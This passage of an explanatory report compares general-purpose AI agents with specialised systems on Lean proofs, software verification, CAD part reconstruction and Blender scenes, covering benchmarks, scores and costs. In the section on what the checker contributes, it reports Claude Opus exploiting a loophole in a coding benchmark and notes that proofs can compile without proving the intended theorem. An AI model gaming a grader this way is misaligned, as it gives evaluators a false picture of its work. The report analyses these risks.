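In this comparison, AxProverBase easily beats the provers that write whole proofs, mostly because of its feedback loop. On a sample of 100 PutnamBench problems, Opus 4.5 and the other general-purpose models that Requena and colleagues tried solved only about 5% with 20 separate attempts and no feedback. Without the loop, then, the general-purpose models had no clear advantage over the trained provers.

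Seed-Prover 1.5, which has both the loop and the special training, did better than AxProverBase wherever both have a score. It also used far more computing time, with a budget equivalent to ten days on one Nvidia H20 chip per problem, whereas AxProverBase cost an average of $12.60. It is unclear from these figures how much of Seed-Prover's lead came from training rather than the larger budget. AxProverBase had the advantage of web search, which could have turned up written solutions to old contest problems, although Requena and colleagues found that search helped less than feedback or notes.

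AxProverBase, the simpler system, scored almost the same as the hybrid Hilbert on a single run and used 4.2 million tokens per problem, compared with about 1.9 billion for Hilbert. The cost saving is probably smaller than the token counts imply, because a token from a small trained prover costs less than one from Opus. Hilbert reached 70% when it had many more attempts.

A second experiment came closer to comparing complete systems. *Numina-Lean-Agent* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) connected Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to Lean through an MCP connector. Using Opus 4.5 with web search turned off, the agent proved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam contest. AxiomProver, a closed system built for formal proof, also proved 12, while Seed-Prover 1.5 proved 11 and Harmonic's Aristotle proved 10. With only 12 problems, a lead of one or two is weak evidence, but the general coding agent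 had at least caught up with the specialised systems.

It did so with help from other general-purpose models. Claude Code alone proved four of the problems. A tool in which Gemini 3 Pro wrote and criticised ordinary mathematical arguments brought the total to 11. For the last problem, Liu and colleagues gave the crucial step to a separate agent, with hints from GPT-5.2. That problem cost about $1,000, while most of the others had a budget of about $50. It also took 34 hours, compared with less than nine for AxiomProver.

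General agents have since taken on much larger proofs. In an early test described in Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, Claude Code could complete many complex steps but needed a human "project manager". Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Claude had produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, working largely on its own for 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems.

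The design of the agents has changed, much as it did between o1-ioi and o3. *Numina Fuse* (Asher, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof system that began the year as a fixed sequence of agents, with people reviewing each stage. It became a single coordinating agent that decides when to call specialists or divide the work.

General agents are also easier to maintain. Lean and Mathlib change often, and Requena and colleagues warn that a prover trained on one version can soon stop being useful. General-purpose models can also be out of date. In the same tests, faulty imports caused a third of Gemini 3 Pro's errors and more than half of Gemini 3 Flash's, often because the models relied on information from older versions. Claude models rarely made that mistake.

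### Proofs about existing software

The same methods can prove that ordinary software is free of certain faults, though such proofs previously took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the largest such project so far, carried out with the company Theorem. Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, the shared components programmers use to build larger programs.

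The project started from *fuzz tests*, which feed a library large numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. Fuzz tests can find a fault but can't establish that none remains, since there are more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs of up to 64 megabytes. According to the Russian news site OpenNET, in a report on the project (2026), the system automatically converted each test into a formal statement, roughly of this form:

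For every input x smaller than 64 MB, running the program on x ends normally.

Claude then wrote a proof in Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), "normally" means without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The 239 entry points are where the tests feed data into the libraries. The proofs came to about 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

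OpenNET reports that the work also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a memory fault in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. A library with such a bug can't satisfy the formal statement, so repeated failures to prove it can reveal the fault.

Claude proved these properties of the compiled machine code, so the guarantee doesn't depend on a correct compiler, but it does depend on accurate models of the processor, here a RISC-V chip, and of the Linux system around it. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 instructions, which are more complicated. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that frontier models produced under expert guidance. It covers the complete run of one x86 program on Linux.

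The project shows that general agents can apply a proof checker to ordinary software on a scale that human experts had not managed. No specialised prover attempted the 123 libraries, so the project is not evidence that general agents are better at this work.

### What the checker contributes

A reliable checker makes mass sampling safe. Suppose a share p of a model's attempts is correct, and the checker always passes correct work but also passes a share f of the wrong attempts. The share of accepted attempts that are correct is then

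p / (p + f(1 − p))

If one attempt in a thousand is correct and the checker passes one wrong attempt in a hundred, only about 9% of the accepted work is correct. With a perfect checker, all of it is correct, however rarely the model succeeds. Tests for programs are often far from perfect. Li and colleagues found that in older collections of contest problems, 30 to 60% of the programs that passed every test were wrong. They added tests to their own collection and reduced the figure to 4%.

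A proof checker used only as a filter helps little when the model almost never produces a valid proof. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 was allowed 1,024 attempts per problem on PutnamBench, with Lean picking out any valid proof, and solved only 7.1% of the problems. AxProverBase made its large gain when the model could read Lean's error messages and repair its proof.

Specialised models benefit from a checker too. Their developers can use it to collect correct examples for training or to reward successful attempts, as the developers of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Seed-Prover 1.5 did. A general-purpose agent benefits most when the checker also explains what went wrong.

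Agents can also exploit a flawed checker. When Datacurve launched DeepSWE in May 2026, it found Claude Opus using a loophole in a coding benchmark, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. DeepSWE 1.1 grades each finished change in a clean, separate environment. Code can also compile in Lean without proving the intended theorem, which is why Requena and colleagues added their second model.

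The harder problem is that a proof can be correct but prove the wrong statement. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult work becomes stating what the software should do and modelling its surroundings. Their employer sells help with that work, but Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, also warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs. The 123 libraries are an example, because a library that never crashes can still return a wrong answer, and only a fuller specification would rule that out. Claude did prove a stronger property for one component, showing that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows the published standard.

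The longer the statement being proved, the more a person still has to check. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, so a mathematician can confirm that the Lean version states the right theorem without reading 13 million lines of proof. For a payroll program, somebody would first have to write down every rule on tax, overtime and sick leave, and the proof checker would not detect a mistake in those rules.

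## Mechanical parts in CAD software

CAD software can check an agent's work much as a compiler checks code. It rejects an instruction it can't carry out, such as rounding an edge that doesn't exist, and it can measure the finished part precisely. Customers also describe mechanical parts largely in numbers, so a program can check the result against more of the request than it could for payroll software. Most experiments give the AI system a picture, mesh or drawing of an existing part and measure how closely it rebuilds that part.

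### What a CAD file holds

Like the bracket's CadQuery program, a FreeCAD file stores a part as a series of steps. The designer first draws a *sketch*, a flat outline of the plate with its length and width marked. An operation turns the sketch into a solid 5 mm thick. A second sketch contains two circles 6 mm in diameter, and another operation cuts them through the plate. The lengths and diameters are *parameters*. The designer can also set constraints, for example that the centre of each hole stays 10 mm from the nearest end of the plate.

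The software lists these steps in a *feature tree* and records which ones depend on others. When someone changes a parameter, the software repeats every step that depends on that parameter (Chen, Xia and Mao, *Parametric CAD Bench v3*, 2026). If the plate becomes 20 mm longer, the holes move with its ends. Each time, a component called the *geometry kernel* calculates the exact surfaces.

A mesh keeps none of these steps and only approximates curves. If it represents the 6 mm hole as a 24-sided polygon with its corners on the circle, the middle of each side lies about 0.03 mm inside the true edge. More triangles would reduce that error but not remove it.

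Engineers often have only a mesh of a part. Pavlov, Gavrilov and colleagues (2026), in *CADMAGEDDON*, mention exports from old systems and suppliers' files that have lost their feature trees. Someone then has to rebuild the part, mostly by hand. Rebuilding is a useful job for AI, but it is easier to check than design because the result can be compared with the original, while a customer who wants a new bracket has no finished one to compare it with.

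### Measuring how well two parts match

Most of these tests use *intersection over union* (IoU), which lays the copy over the original and compares volumes:

IoU = (volume that both parts fill) / (volume that at least one of them fills)

A perfect copy scores 1, and two parts that don't overlap at all score 0.

Suppose the bracket is a 100 × 40 × 5 mm plate with two 6 mm holes and a volume of about 19,717 mm³. A copy without holes fills 20,000 mm³ and contains all of the original, so its IoU is 19,717 / 20,000, or 0.986. A copy with perfect holes that is 6 mm thick instead of 5 mm has an IoU of 5/6, or 0.83. The copy without holes scores far higher, even though it can't be bolted to anything and the thicker copy might still work.

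Tests usually calculate IoU on a grid of small cubes. On a grid as coarse as the one in Faruqi and colleagues' repair tool, a 5.7 mm hole instead of a 6 mm one would barely change the score. IoU therefore detects a wrong overall shape well but is poor at catching the small errors that make a part useless.

### General-purpose models without tools

*CADBench* (Doris, Sony and colleagues, 2026), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a single-shot comparison for the general-purpose models. It tested eleven systems on rebuilding 18,000 parts and other objects. Each system received a mesh or images and wrote a CAD program.

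The table shows the results for clean meshes and for a single grey image. Surface IoU is the share of each surface that lies close to the other (within 1% of the part's diagonal). Scores are medians across the parts in each group, and a program that fails to produce a valid solid counts as zero.

| System | Type | Input | IoU | Surface IoU | Valid solids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADFit | Specialised | Mesh | 0.859 | 0.679 | 98% |
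| CADEvolve | Specialised | Mesh | 0.707 | 0.498 | 97% |
| Cadrille | Specialised | Mesh | 0.687 | 0.517 | 94% |
| CAD-Recode | Specialised | Mesh | 0.673 | 0.503 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | General-purpose | One image | 0.412 | 0.108 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General-purpose | One image | 0.382 | 0.106 | 73% |
| CAD-Coder | Specialised | One image | 0.354 | 0.115 | 95% |
| Kimi K2.6 | General-purpose | One image | 0.224 | 0.042 | 62% |
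| GPT-5.4 | General-purpose | One image | 0.158 | 0.029 | 51% |

Two smaller general-purpose models from the Qwen family scored close to zero.

The systems that received a mesh did far better, but a mesh shows the whole part, while a single image hides the back. It is fairer to compare systems that received the same image. Of these, Opus 4.7 scored 0.412 and CAD-Coder, a specialised model that writes CAD programs from pictures, scored 0.354. But CAD-Coder was slightly ahead on surface IoU and much more likely to produce a valid solid. Its specialised training seems to have helped mainly with writing programs that run.

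Failed programs also lower the general-purpose models' IoU. If more than half of a model's programs fail in a group of parts, its median IoU for that group is zero, however good the others are. GPT-5.4 was close to this threshold, with 51% valid solids overall.

Unlike the single-shot models, CADFit builds a part one operation at a time and tests each operation against the target mesh, using numerical search and a learned guide to likely sketches. It took much longer than the other systems but handled complicated parts better. Its high score comes as much from this checking as from specialised training.

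Specialised systems also did worse when their input differed from what they had been trained on. When Doris and colleagues distorted the surfaces of the meshes, CADEvolve's IoU fell from 0.707 to 0.130. CADEvolve turns a mesh into pictures before it writes a program, so the distortion probably produced pictures unlike those in its training. The other three lost between 0.05 and 0.16, with CADFit losing least. CAD-Coder lost almost 0.2 when it received four views of a part instead of one, although four views contain more information. The general-purpose models' scores changed little between kinds of image.

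Doris and colleagues point out that tools and repeated correction might have improved the general-purpose models' scores. A later test, BenchCAD, measured how much these improve scores.

### Why BenchCAD's scores are not one series

*BenchCAD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 17,900 CAD programs for parts in 106 families, such as gears, springs and twist drills. About half of the families follow published industrial standards. In the main task, a model receives images of a part from four sides and writes a program that reproduces the part. The main score is the average intersection over union (IoU) between the two shapes, measured on a grid with 64 cells per side.

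General-purpose models did badly when the test appeared in May 2026. Pavlov and colleagues list leaderboard IoU scores of 0.355 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.279 for Claude Opus 4.7. Models often replaced a difficult operation, such as sweeping a shape along a spiral, with a simple extrusion. In a blog post about the test, Zhang (2026) describes parts with roughly the right outline but no threads or rounded edges.

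In September, OpenAI reported a BenchCAD score of 95.9% for GPT-6 Astra. Stevenson (2026), in *AI CAD Models Approach 100% Accuracy on BenchCAD Benchmark*, wrote that AI had gone from 20% to 96% in eight months. The working conditions had also changed, so the increase doesn't measure improvement in the models alone. Astra could run Python to render its part, measure it and revise the program before submitting it.

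Based on the Claude scores on the leaderboard, about two thirds of the increase came with the newer model and one third with the tools. Opus 4.7 scored 0.279 without tools, while Opus 5.5 scored 0.730 without tools and 0.962 with them. The split is approximate because the entries cover different subsets of the parts. Small differences between companies' scores are also unreliable. OpenAI notes that the Claude scores in its comparison come from a version of the test with three modifications.

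The 95.9% is an average overlap, not the share of parts that Astra built correctly. The bracket without holes would score higher than that.

Even so, these results reverse the order found in CADBench. CADENA, a specialised system that builds a part step by step and compares it with the target as it goes, scored 0.910 on all 17,900 parts, working from the meshes. The general agents, Opus 5.5 and Astra, did slightly better, scoring about 0.96 on samples of up to 1,000 parts, although they had only pictures, which give less information about each part.

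Scores fell again on BenchCAD 2.0, released in October. The BenchCAD roadmap had described it from the start as a test of agents, with tools, feedback and several rounds of revision. Some of its tasks use dimensioned engineering drawings, and some involve assemblies of several parts. In the task most like the original one, an agent rebuilds a single part from four rendered views. On that task, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.59, and Astra scored 0.58.

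The new score uses a finer grid, with 128 cells per side, and corrects for overlap that would occur by chance. IoU makes up 80% of the score, and the other 20% depends on whether the copy has the right number of separate bodies, through-holes and internal cavities, so a bracket without its holes now loses marks. This addition can't explain the whole drop, because an agent with an IoU term of 0.96 would score 0.77 even if it got nothing for the other 20%. The new parts must be harder or the corrected IoU stricter, but the scores alone don't show which.

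BenchCAD 2.1 followed in November. *BenchCAD's Latest Score Suggests a Very Fast AI-CAD Future* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 0.754 in the standard harness and 0.835 in Claude Code. The older Fable 5.1 scored 0.444 in Claude Code, so the newer model nearly doubled the score under the same conditions. BenchCAD's developers warn against comparing scores from different harnesses or between versions 2.0 and 2.1.

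| Version | Task | Tools | Measure | Leading scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BenchCAD 1, May | One part from four views | No | IoU, 64-cell grid | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.355 |
| BenchCAD 1, later models | One part from four views | No | IoU, 64-cell grid | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 0.747 |
| BenchCAD 1, later models | One part from four views | Yes | IoU, 64-cell grid | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 0.963; GPT-6 Astra, 0.959 |
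| BenchCAD 2.0 | One part from four views, 28 private cases | Yes | 80% corrected IoU on a 128-cell grid, 20% holes and bodies | Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, 0.59 |
| BenchCAD 2.1 | 100 cases in six tasks, including assemblies and circuit boards | Yes | Overall score | Claude Fable 5.2, 0.754 (standard harness) |

Building a physical prototype is a more demanding test than any of these scores. Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026) describes a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet that Claude designed. According to Stevenson, Claude chose the components, laid out the circuit boards, wrote the software and modelled 3D-printable cases that had to fit the boards. Anthropic reports that the prototypes worked without any fixes to their circuitry. About a year earlier, its models could not reliably lay out a circuit board.

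### Agents in FreeCAD

A BenchCAD program only has to produce the right shape. Parametric CAD Bench, from the company gNucleus AI, also requires an editable FreeCAD file with its sketches, operations and feature tree. Chen and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and harness on version 3 in September 2026. All were general agents, so the test doesn't compare them with specialised generators.

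The 100 tasks are of three kinds. In 30, the agent builds a part from a written description and a list of dimensions. In another 30, it builds a part from text, then builds a modified version of that part. In the remaining 40, it receives only an engineering drawing.

The scoring has two halves. The geometry score, g, compares the part with a hidden reference on volume, surface area, surface types, mass distribution and face positions. It is much stricter than IoU. A part gets no credit for volume if it is off by 1% or more, so the bracket without holes, which is 1.4% too large, would get none. The whole geometry score is zero if any overall dimension is off by 10%, or if the agent saves a fixed shape instead of editable features.

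The specification score, s, depends on the dimensions named in the task. For a task with at least ten dimensions, the agent loses 0.1 for each one that is wrong by more than about 1%, or that the grader can't find in the file. Ten failures therefore reduce s to zero, however many dimensions the task contains. The reward combines the two scores:

reward = 2gs / (g + s)

This formula, the harmonic mean, gives zero if either score is zero. With g = 0.5 and s = 0.3, the reward is 0.375.

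One of the creation tasks is a flat plate 280 mm wide, 549 mm tall and 8 mm thick. Diagonal struts divide it into 17 triangular openings and one six-sided opening, and the task lists 86 dimensions. Nine of the 13 systems scored zero. Opus 5.5 in Claude Code scored zero because it got 12 dimensions wrong. Astra got seven wrong and scored 0.375, as in the example above. Claude Fable 5.1 got every dimension right and scored 0.999.

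On another part, a forked connector, Fable 5.1 met all 44 named dimensions but scored only 0.419 overall because its geometry score was 0.265. A part can evidently have every listed dimension and still have the wrong shape. The geometry score can also be too low for a correct shape. Chen and colleagues point out that dividing the shape's faces differently can reduce the score by up to half.

The best system overall, Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, had an average reward of 61.03%. The table compares it with the same model in a simpler harness, mini-swe-agent, and with the previous model in Claude Code.

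| System | Text to part | Create and edit | Drawing to part | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 50.87% | 39.69% | 84.66% | 61.03% |
| Opus 5.5, mini-swe-agent | 42.79% | 41.38% | 81.77% | 57.96% |
| Opus 5, Claude Code | 49.48% | 36.52% | 62.64% | 50.86% |

Changing the model mattered more than changing the harness. Opus 5.5 scored ten points higher than Opus 5, mostly because it was much better with drawings. The three-point difference between the harnesses could be due to chance.

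The three kinds of task use different parts, so the high scores on drawings don't prove that a drawing is easier to follow than text. But a drawing gives the agent the numbers that a rendered picture lacks. The same model scored 0.59 on BenchCAD 2.0 from pictures, though with different parts and a different scoring rule.

The create-and-edit scores are low partly because the agent has to deliver two files, and a zero on either gives a zero for the task. In the plain creation tasks, 22.6% of attempts scored zero. If each of the two files had that chance of failing independently, the share of zeros would be 1 − (1 − 0.226)², or about 40%. The actual share was 41.5%. The starting parts were simpler than those in the creation tasks, so the edited versions were probably somewhat harder. Chance doesn't explain all the zeros, because all 13 systems scored zero on the same five create-and-edit tasks.

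Of the 1,300 attempts, 393 scored zero. Most of these produced a finished model with the wrong geometry, and only 23 ended in an error. Agents might have caught some of the geometry mistakes by comparing their parts with the request more carefully.

Astra was the cheapest system for its score. It averaged 56.87%, took about 14 minutes per task and cost about $3.20. Opus 5.5 in Claude Code took about 33 minutes and cost about $5.75. Fable 5.1 scored almost the same as Astra but cost roughly three times as much. Specialised generators such as Arko-T work faster, but this test did not include them.

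### Changing an existing part

Designers spend much of their time changing existing parts, and the create-and-edit tasks only partly test that skill. The agent starts with its own part instead of a colleague's file. Chen and colleagues also don't check that the agent reuses the first file, so it may build a second part from scratch.

BenchCAD 1 includes a more direct test. The model receives an existing CAD program and a written instruction, and has to change the program accordingly. Plain IoU would be misleading here, because most edits leave nearly all of the part unchanged. If the customer wants the bracket's holes widened from 6 to 8 mm, the untouched bracket already has an IoU of 0.989 with the desired one. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure how much of the remaining gap the model closes:

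edit score = (IoU after the edit − IoU before it) / (1 − IoU before it)

Negative results count as 0. A model scores 0 if it does nothing, about 0.5 if it widens only one of the two holes, and 1 if it widens both.

The models in the May tests handled nearly all the simple edits, such as replacing one number. They had trouble when one change required others, and every model did worse at editing than at writing new programs. When the researchers replaced the written instruction with a picture of the desired part, which gives no dimensions, all scores fell almost to zero.

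Requests from working designers are harder still. The CAD-Edit-3D test contains 192 editing requests collected by experts (Autodesk, 2026). GPT-5.2 scored highest of the models tested but performed far worse than human CAD experts. The results depended heavily on the harness, and models that kept working for longer did better. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap, but McCarthy and Perrett (2026), writing for Autodesk's research group in July, still found that no frontier model came close to a human designer.

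Tests of function support the same conclusion. An editable file is only useful to the customer if the edits work, and *CADEngBench* (2026) checks whether a part responds correctly when someone changes its parameters and whether it joins properly to other parts. Current models struggled with both.

### Letting algorithms supply the numbers

A general agent can avoid many errors in dimensions if it doesn't have to choose the dimensions itself. In CADMAGEDDON, the system built by Pavlov and colleagues, a general-purpose model decides which features a part has, and ordinary geometric algorithms measure them. The model, Qwen3.8-27B, is small enough to run on one 48 GB graphics card, so a company can keep confidential parts on its own computers.

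The system starts with a mesh. For the bracket, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The algorithms find the heights at which the cross-section changes and fit lines and circles to the mesh. They give each result a short name, such as R1 for the plate's outline and C1 and C2 for the holes.
2. The model looks at pictures and short reports, then gives a command, such as extruding R1 from the bottom level to the top.
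3. A program looks up the measurements behind those names, writes the CadQuery code and runs it.
4. The algorithms compare the new solid with the mesh and list any missing or extra material. At this point, the material that fills the two holes is extra.
5. The model cuts C1 and C2 and checks the difference again.

The algorithm gets the diameter by fitting a circle to the mesh, so the model never has to write "6 mm". The loop ends when the remaining difference is small enough or stops shrinking, or when the model has used its 30 or 60 commands.

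Trained models and fitting algorithms make up for each other's weaknesses. Pavlov and colleagues argue that trained models lose accuracy because they have to predict every number, often after learning from programs with rounded values. Fitting algorithms recover the numbers well but can wrongly infer how the designer put the part together. In the scanning software that engineers already use, a person chooses the features and the software fits the dimensions, whereas CADMAGEDDON uses a model to choose the features.

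The table compares results on two sets of 300 parts. DeepCAD contains mostly simple shapes, and MCB contains real mechanical components. The score in the last column measures whether the surfaces are the right type, such as flat, cylindrical or conical. The IoU and surface scores leave out parts for which a system produced no geometry.

| System | Type | IoU, DeepCAD | IoU, MCB | Surface match, MCB |
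|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADMAGEDDON | General agent | Over 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.818 |
| CADFather | Hybrid | 0.980 | 0.862 | 0.705 |
| CADENA | Specialised, step by step | 0.949 | 0.827 | 0.660 |
| StepCAD | Specialised, with search | 0.884 | 0.674 | 0.495 |
| CADFit | Specialised, with search | 0.863 | 0.679 | 0.545 |

This is both an agent comparison and a hybrid comparison. CADFather uses the same Qwen model as CADMAGEDDON, but its model chooses among operations proposed by a trained generator and other programs. CADMAGEDDON, which has no trained generator, did better, most clearly on real components. On gears and impellers, for instance, the other systems reproduced the disc or hub but merged or left out teeth and blades. CADFit's scores are less certain because it ran under a fixed time limit and produced nothing for almost a quarter of the parts.

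To test how much the geometric tools contribute, Pavlov and colleagues also ran the same model in Qwen Code, an ordinary coding harness. Both versions received meshes of 23 parts from BenchCAD 2.0. The model scored 0.790 in Qwen Code, at $2.71 per part, and 0.933 in CADMAGEDDON, at $1.05 per part.

The comparison somewhat favours CADMAGEDDON. Its score uses the best of up to five attempts at each part, whereas the ordinary harness had two. The ordinary harness also returned nothing for two parts and scored zero on them. On the 21 parts it finished, it averaged about 0.865. Much of the improvement therefore came from finishing every part, and some may have come from the extra attempts.

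CADMAGEDDON's 0.933 is not directly comparable with the 0.59 that Opus 5.5 scored on BenchCAD 2.0, because Opus 5.5 worked from four pictures of other parts, while CADMAGEDDON had complete meshes. Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.790 from meshes even in an ordinary harness, so the richer input probably explains much of the difference.

A mesh also provides an unusually good check, because after every step CADMAGEDDON can calculate exactly where its part differs from the target. Someone designing a new bracket from a written request has no target mesh, so the method would need other checks, such as comparing the part's measurements with the listed dimensions.

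The system also assumes a clean mesh of a single part, and Pavlov and colleagues have not tested it on real scans. If the algorithms fail to detect a feature, the model usually can't build it properly. On one part with 51 through-holes, the system built at most two. Its programs are less convenient to edit than Arko-T's because dimensions appear as plain numbers scattered through the code instead of as named parameters. A second version, which writes native FreeCAD files, scored 0.925 on the same 23 parts.

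### Training a model to use CAD tools

CADMAGEDDON changes the tools but not the model. ToolCAD instead leaves the tools unchanged and uses *reinforcement learning* to train a language model to use CAD software. The model tries a task repeatedly, and training favours the attempts that earn a higher reward. IterCAD, a related system, learns to write and edit CAD programs over several rounds of running them. Like Seed-Prover 1.5 in mathematics, these systems combine specialised training with the agent loop, so their results don't belong clearly to either general-purpose agents or specialised generative models.

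Specialised training may not carry over to unfamiliar parts. Zhang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on BenchCAD, then repeated the training with ten families of mechanical parts left out. Training improved the model's results on the families it had seen, but much less on those left out, especially the ones that needed advanced operations. The model wrote each program in one pass, so a trained agent that can measure an unfamiliar part and correct its mistakes might do better.

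## 3D scenes in Blender

Blender is a free program for making 3D models, animations and rendered images. Its users care less about exact measurements than engineers do. Someone who asks for a pelican on a bicycle wants it to look right, which a geometry kernel can't test. Experiments on 3D scenes therefore rely heavily on human voters, AI judges and measures of similarity between images or shapes. In these evaluations, general agents and the best specialised generators make objects of similar quality. Agents are better at editing them, but much slower.

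### How a generator makes a textured mesh

A 3D generator such as TRELLIS.2 usually builds an object's surface by diffusion, guided by one picture. It also adds a *texture*, the colours that software wraps around the mesh. The picture shows only one side of the object, so the generator predicts the back from similar objects in its training data.

The resulting mesh often has too many triangles for a game, which has to redraw many objects many times a second. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *MeshAxiom* that generators such as TRELLIS.2 produce hundreds of thousands to millions of triangles from one picture. The 600,000 game-engine objects they collected for training each have fewer than 20,000 faces. Other software can simplify a dense mesh, but doing so loses some of the shape.

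The mesh also has no named parts. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Procedura* that a separate program has to divide it afterwards, and that the cuts follow the shape of the surface rather than the object's meaningful parts. An animator who wants to bend one finger of a robot hand may find that the finger isn't a separate piece.

### How an agent builds a scene

An agent usually controls Blender by writing Python. To make a bicycle wheel, its script might create a ring for the tyre and a thin cylinder for one spoke, then copy the spoke around the hub. With n spokes, spoke k sits at the angle

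θₖ = 2πk / n

Further lines of the script add materials, lights and a camera, and Blender renders a picture. If the picture shows spokes poking through the tyre, the agent shortens them in the script and runs it again.

*LL3M* (2025) describes an early version of this loop that used several general-purpose models. GPT-4o planned the object, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the code, and Gemini 2.0 Flash checked the renders for faults. The coding model could search 1,729 pages of Blender's documentation. The user could then ask for changes, such as armrests on a chair. A single current model can do all of these jobs. The developers shut down LL3M's server after Claude 3.7 Sonnet was withdrawn.

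Connectors let an agent work in an open Blender session. Volunteers built several, including BlenderMCP in 2025, before Anthropic announced its own. *BlenderWorld* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that used a connector to inspect the scene, run Python, import objects and render. An agent can thus get a wheel's position from Blender instead of estimating it from a picture.

### Three prompts and a pelican

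On 5 September 2026, Willison told GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex, to use the copy of Blender on a Mac to "render a scene of a pelican riding a bicycle". Astra didn't need a connector, and returned a picture 2 minutes 39 seconds later. It showed a white pelican on a turquoise bicycle, with its wings stretched forward to the handlebars.

Willison then asked for "a background and a lot of flair". In 3 minutes 51 seconds, Astra added a boardwalk, beach huts, palm trees and balloons. Finally, he asked Astra to "make it a whole lot better". After another 5 minutes 59 seconds, the pelican was riding at sunset with flowers in a basket. The three rounds took about 12 and a half minutes in total.

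Each round produced a Blender file (.blend) and the Python script for the scene, so an artist can move the camera or remove a balloon without prompting again. Willison also published the session transcript. At the end, Willison had Astra write instructions for using Blender, based on what it had learned, and reused them for other scenes.

This was one informal, undemanding test. The prompts specified almost nothing, so many different pictures would have satisfied them, and few people would notice slightly wrong proportions in a cartoon pelican.

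### Demonstrations and success rates

OpenAI's demonstrations are more ambitious. In one, according to Creative Bloq, Astra modelled a house in Blender and turned it into a scene a client can walk through in Unreal Engine 5, a game engine. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) also mentions a city scene in Unity, another game engine, and an animated car transmission made with FreeCAD and Blender. Such demonstrations show that an agent can do a job at least once, but not how often it fails.

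The artists quoted by Creative Bloq had a different objection. The creator of the puma on Blender 5.2's opening screen was disgusted to see the artwork in an OpenAI advertisement. Other users resented that Blender, a free program that had long supported independent artists, was helping to promote their replacement.

BlenderWorld gives a better idea of how often agents succeed. Its 223 tasks range from products and buildings to animals and scientific models, and many include a reference picture or video. AI judges inspect the Blender file and new renders of it, checking an average of 12 yes-or-no requirements per task. They also grade the overall look. Astra had the highest combined score, 79.9 out of 100, but met every requirement on only 42.2% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 had the second-highest combined score, 73.0.

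Some of the failed scenes looked right from one camera position but wrong from another. Others had objects that didn't touch where they should. Fang and colleagues found that agents looked at their renders but had trouble using what they saw to make the right repair.

Newer models have much the same difficulty with reference pictures. *Frontier3DBench* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on objects and scenes in Blender and on interactive worlds in Unreal Engine. The table shows scores out of 100 for three of them.

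| Model | Object from text | Object from one picture | Scene from text | Scene from a photograph | Unreal world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 82.1 | 66.3 | 79.9 | 60.9 | 58.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.5 | 62.3 | 74.7 | 53.9 | 61.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.1 | 58.0 | 73.3 | 54.4 | 58.2 |

All 11 models scored lower when they had to copy a reference than when they worked from text. The scoring rules differ, which may explain part of the gap, but copying is also more constrained because the model must build the particular kitchen in a photograph rather than any kitchen that fits a written request.

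The Unreal results are relevant to OpenAI's house. Across all the models, the average score was 83 points for single mechanisms, but 21 for keeping moving parts clear of obstacles and 30 for completing a whole activity. For example, a door might open on command but pass through a cupboard.

Both benchmarks used OpenAI models as judges, which could favour OpenAI's agents. This matters more for the ranking than for the failures.

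### Scripts that run and shapes that look right

At the start of 2026, the main problem was that many AI-written Blender scripts crashed. *CodeGen-3D* (Ji, Aditya et al., 2026) tested eight general-purpose models, which wrote scripts from 100 descriptions of objects in one pass. Depending on the model, between 21% and 92% of the scripts failed. Either specialised training or a feedback loop was enough to prevent most crashes. The failure rate was only 3 to 4% for BlenderLLM, a model trained to write such scripts, and for an agent that corrected its own errors.

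In *3DCodeBench*, Gao, Shu and colleagues (2026) measured crashes separately from bad shapes. They asked 12 general-purpose models to write Blender scripts for objects in 212 categories, including furniture, plants and animals, from text or pictures. On average, 69% of the scripts ran at the first attempt. When the models could see the error message and try again up to twice, 97% ran. Most crashes came from commands that had changed in Blender 5.0, and the models could usually fix them from the error message. General-purpose models therefore no longer needed special training to write a script that runs.

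For the look of the objects, Gao and colleagues collected about 3,100 votes from people who saw two results side by side. They converted the votes into ratings like those in chess, where the expected share of votes for model A over model B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

GPT-5.5 had the highest rating, 1163, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 1147. Claude Opus 4.7 had 1006, which means voters would prefer GPT-5.5's object to Opus 4.7's about 71% of the time. Opus 4.7's objects were also rated lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but its scripts ran at the first attempt more often (91% compared with 73%). The votes covered only scripts that ran, so the ratings don't measure reliability.

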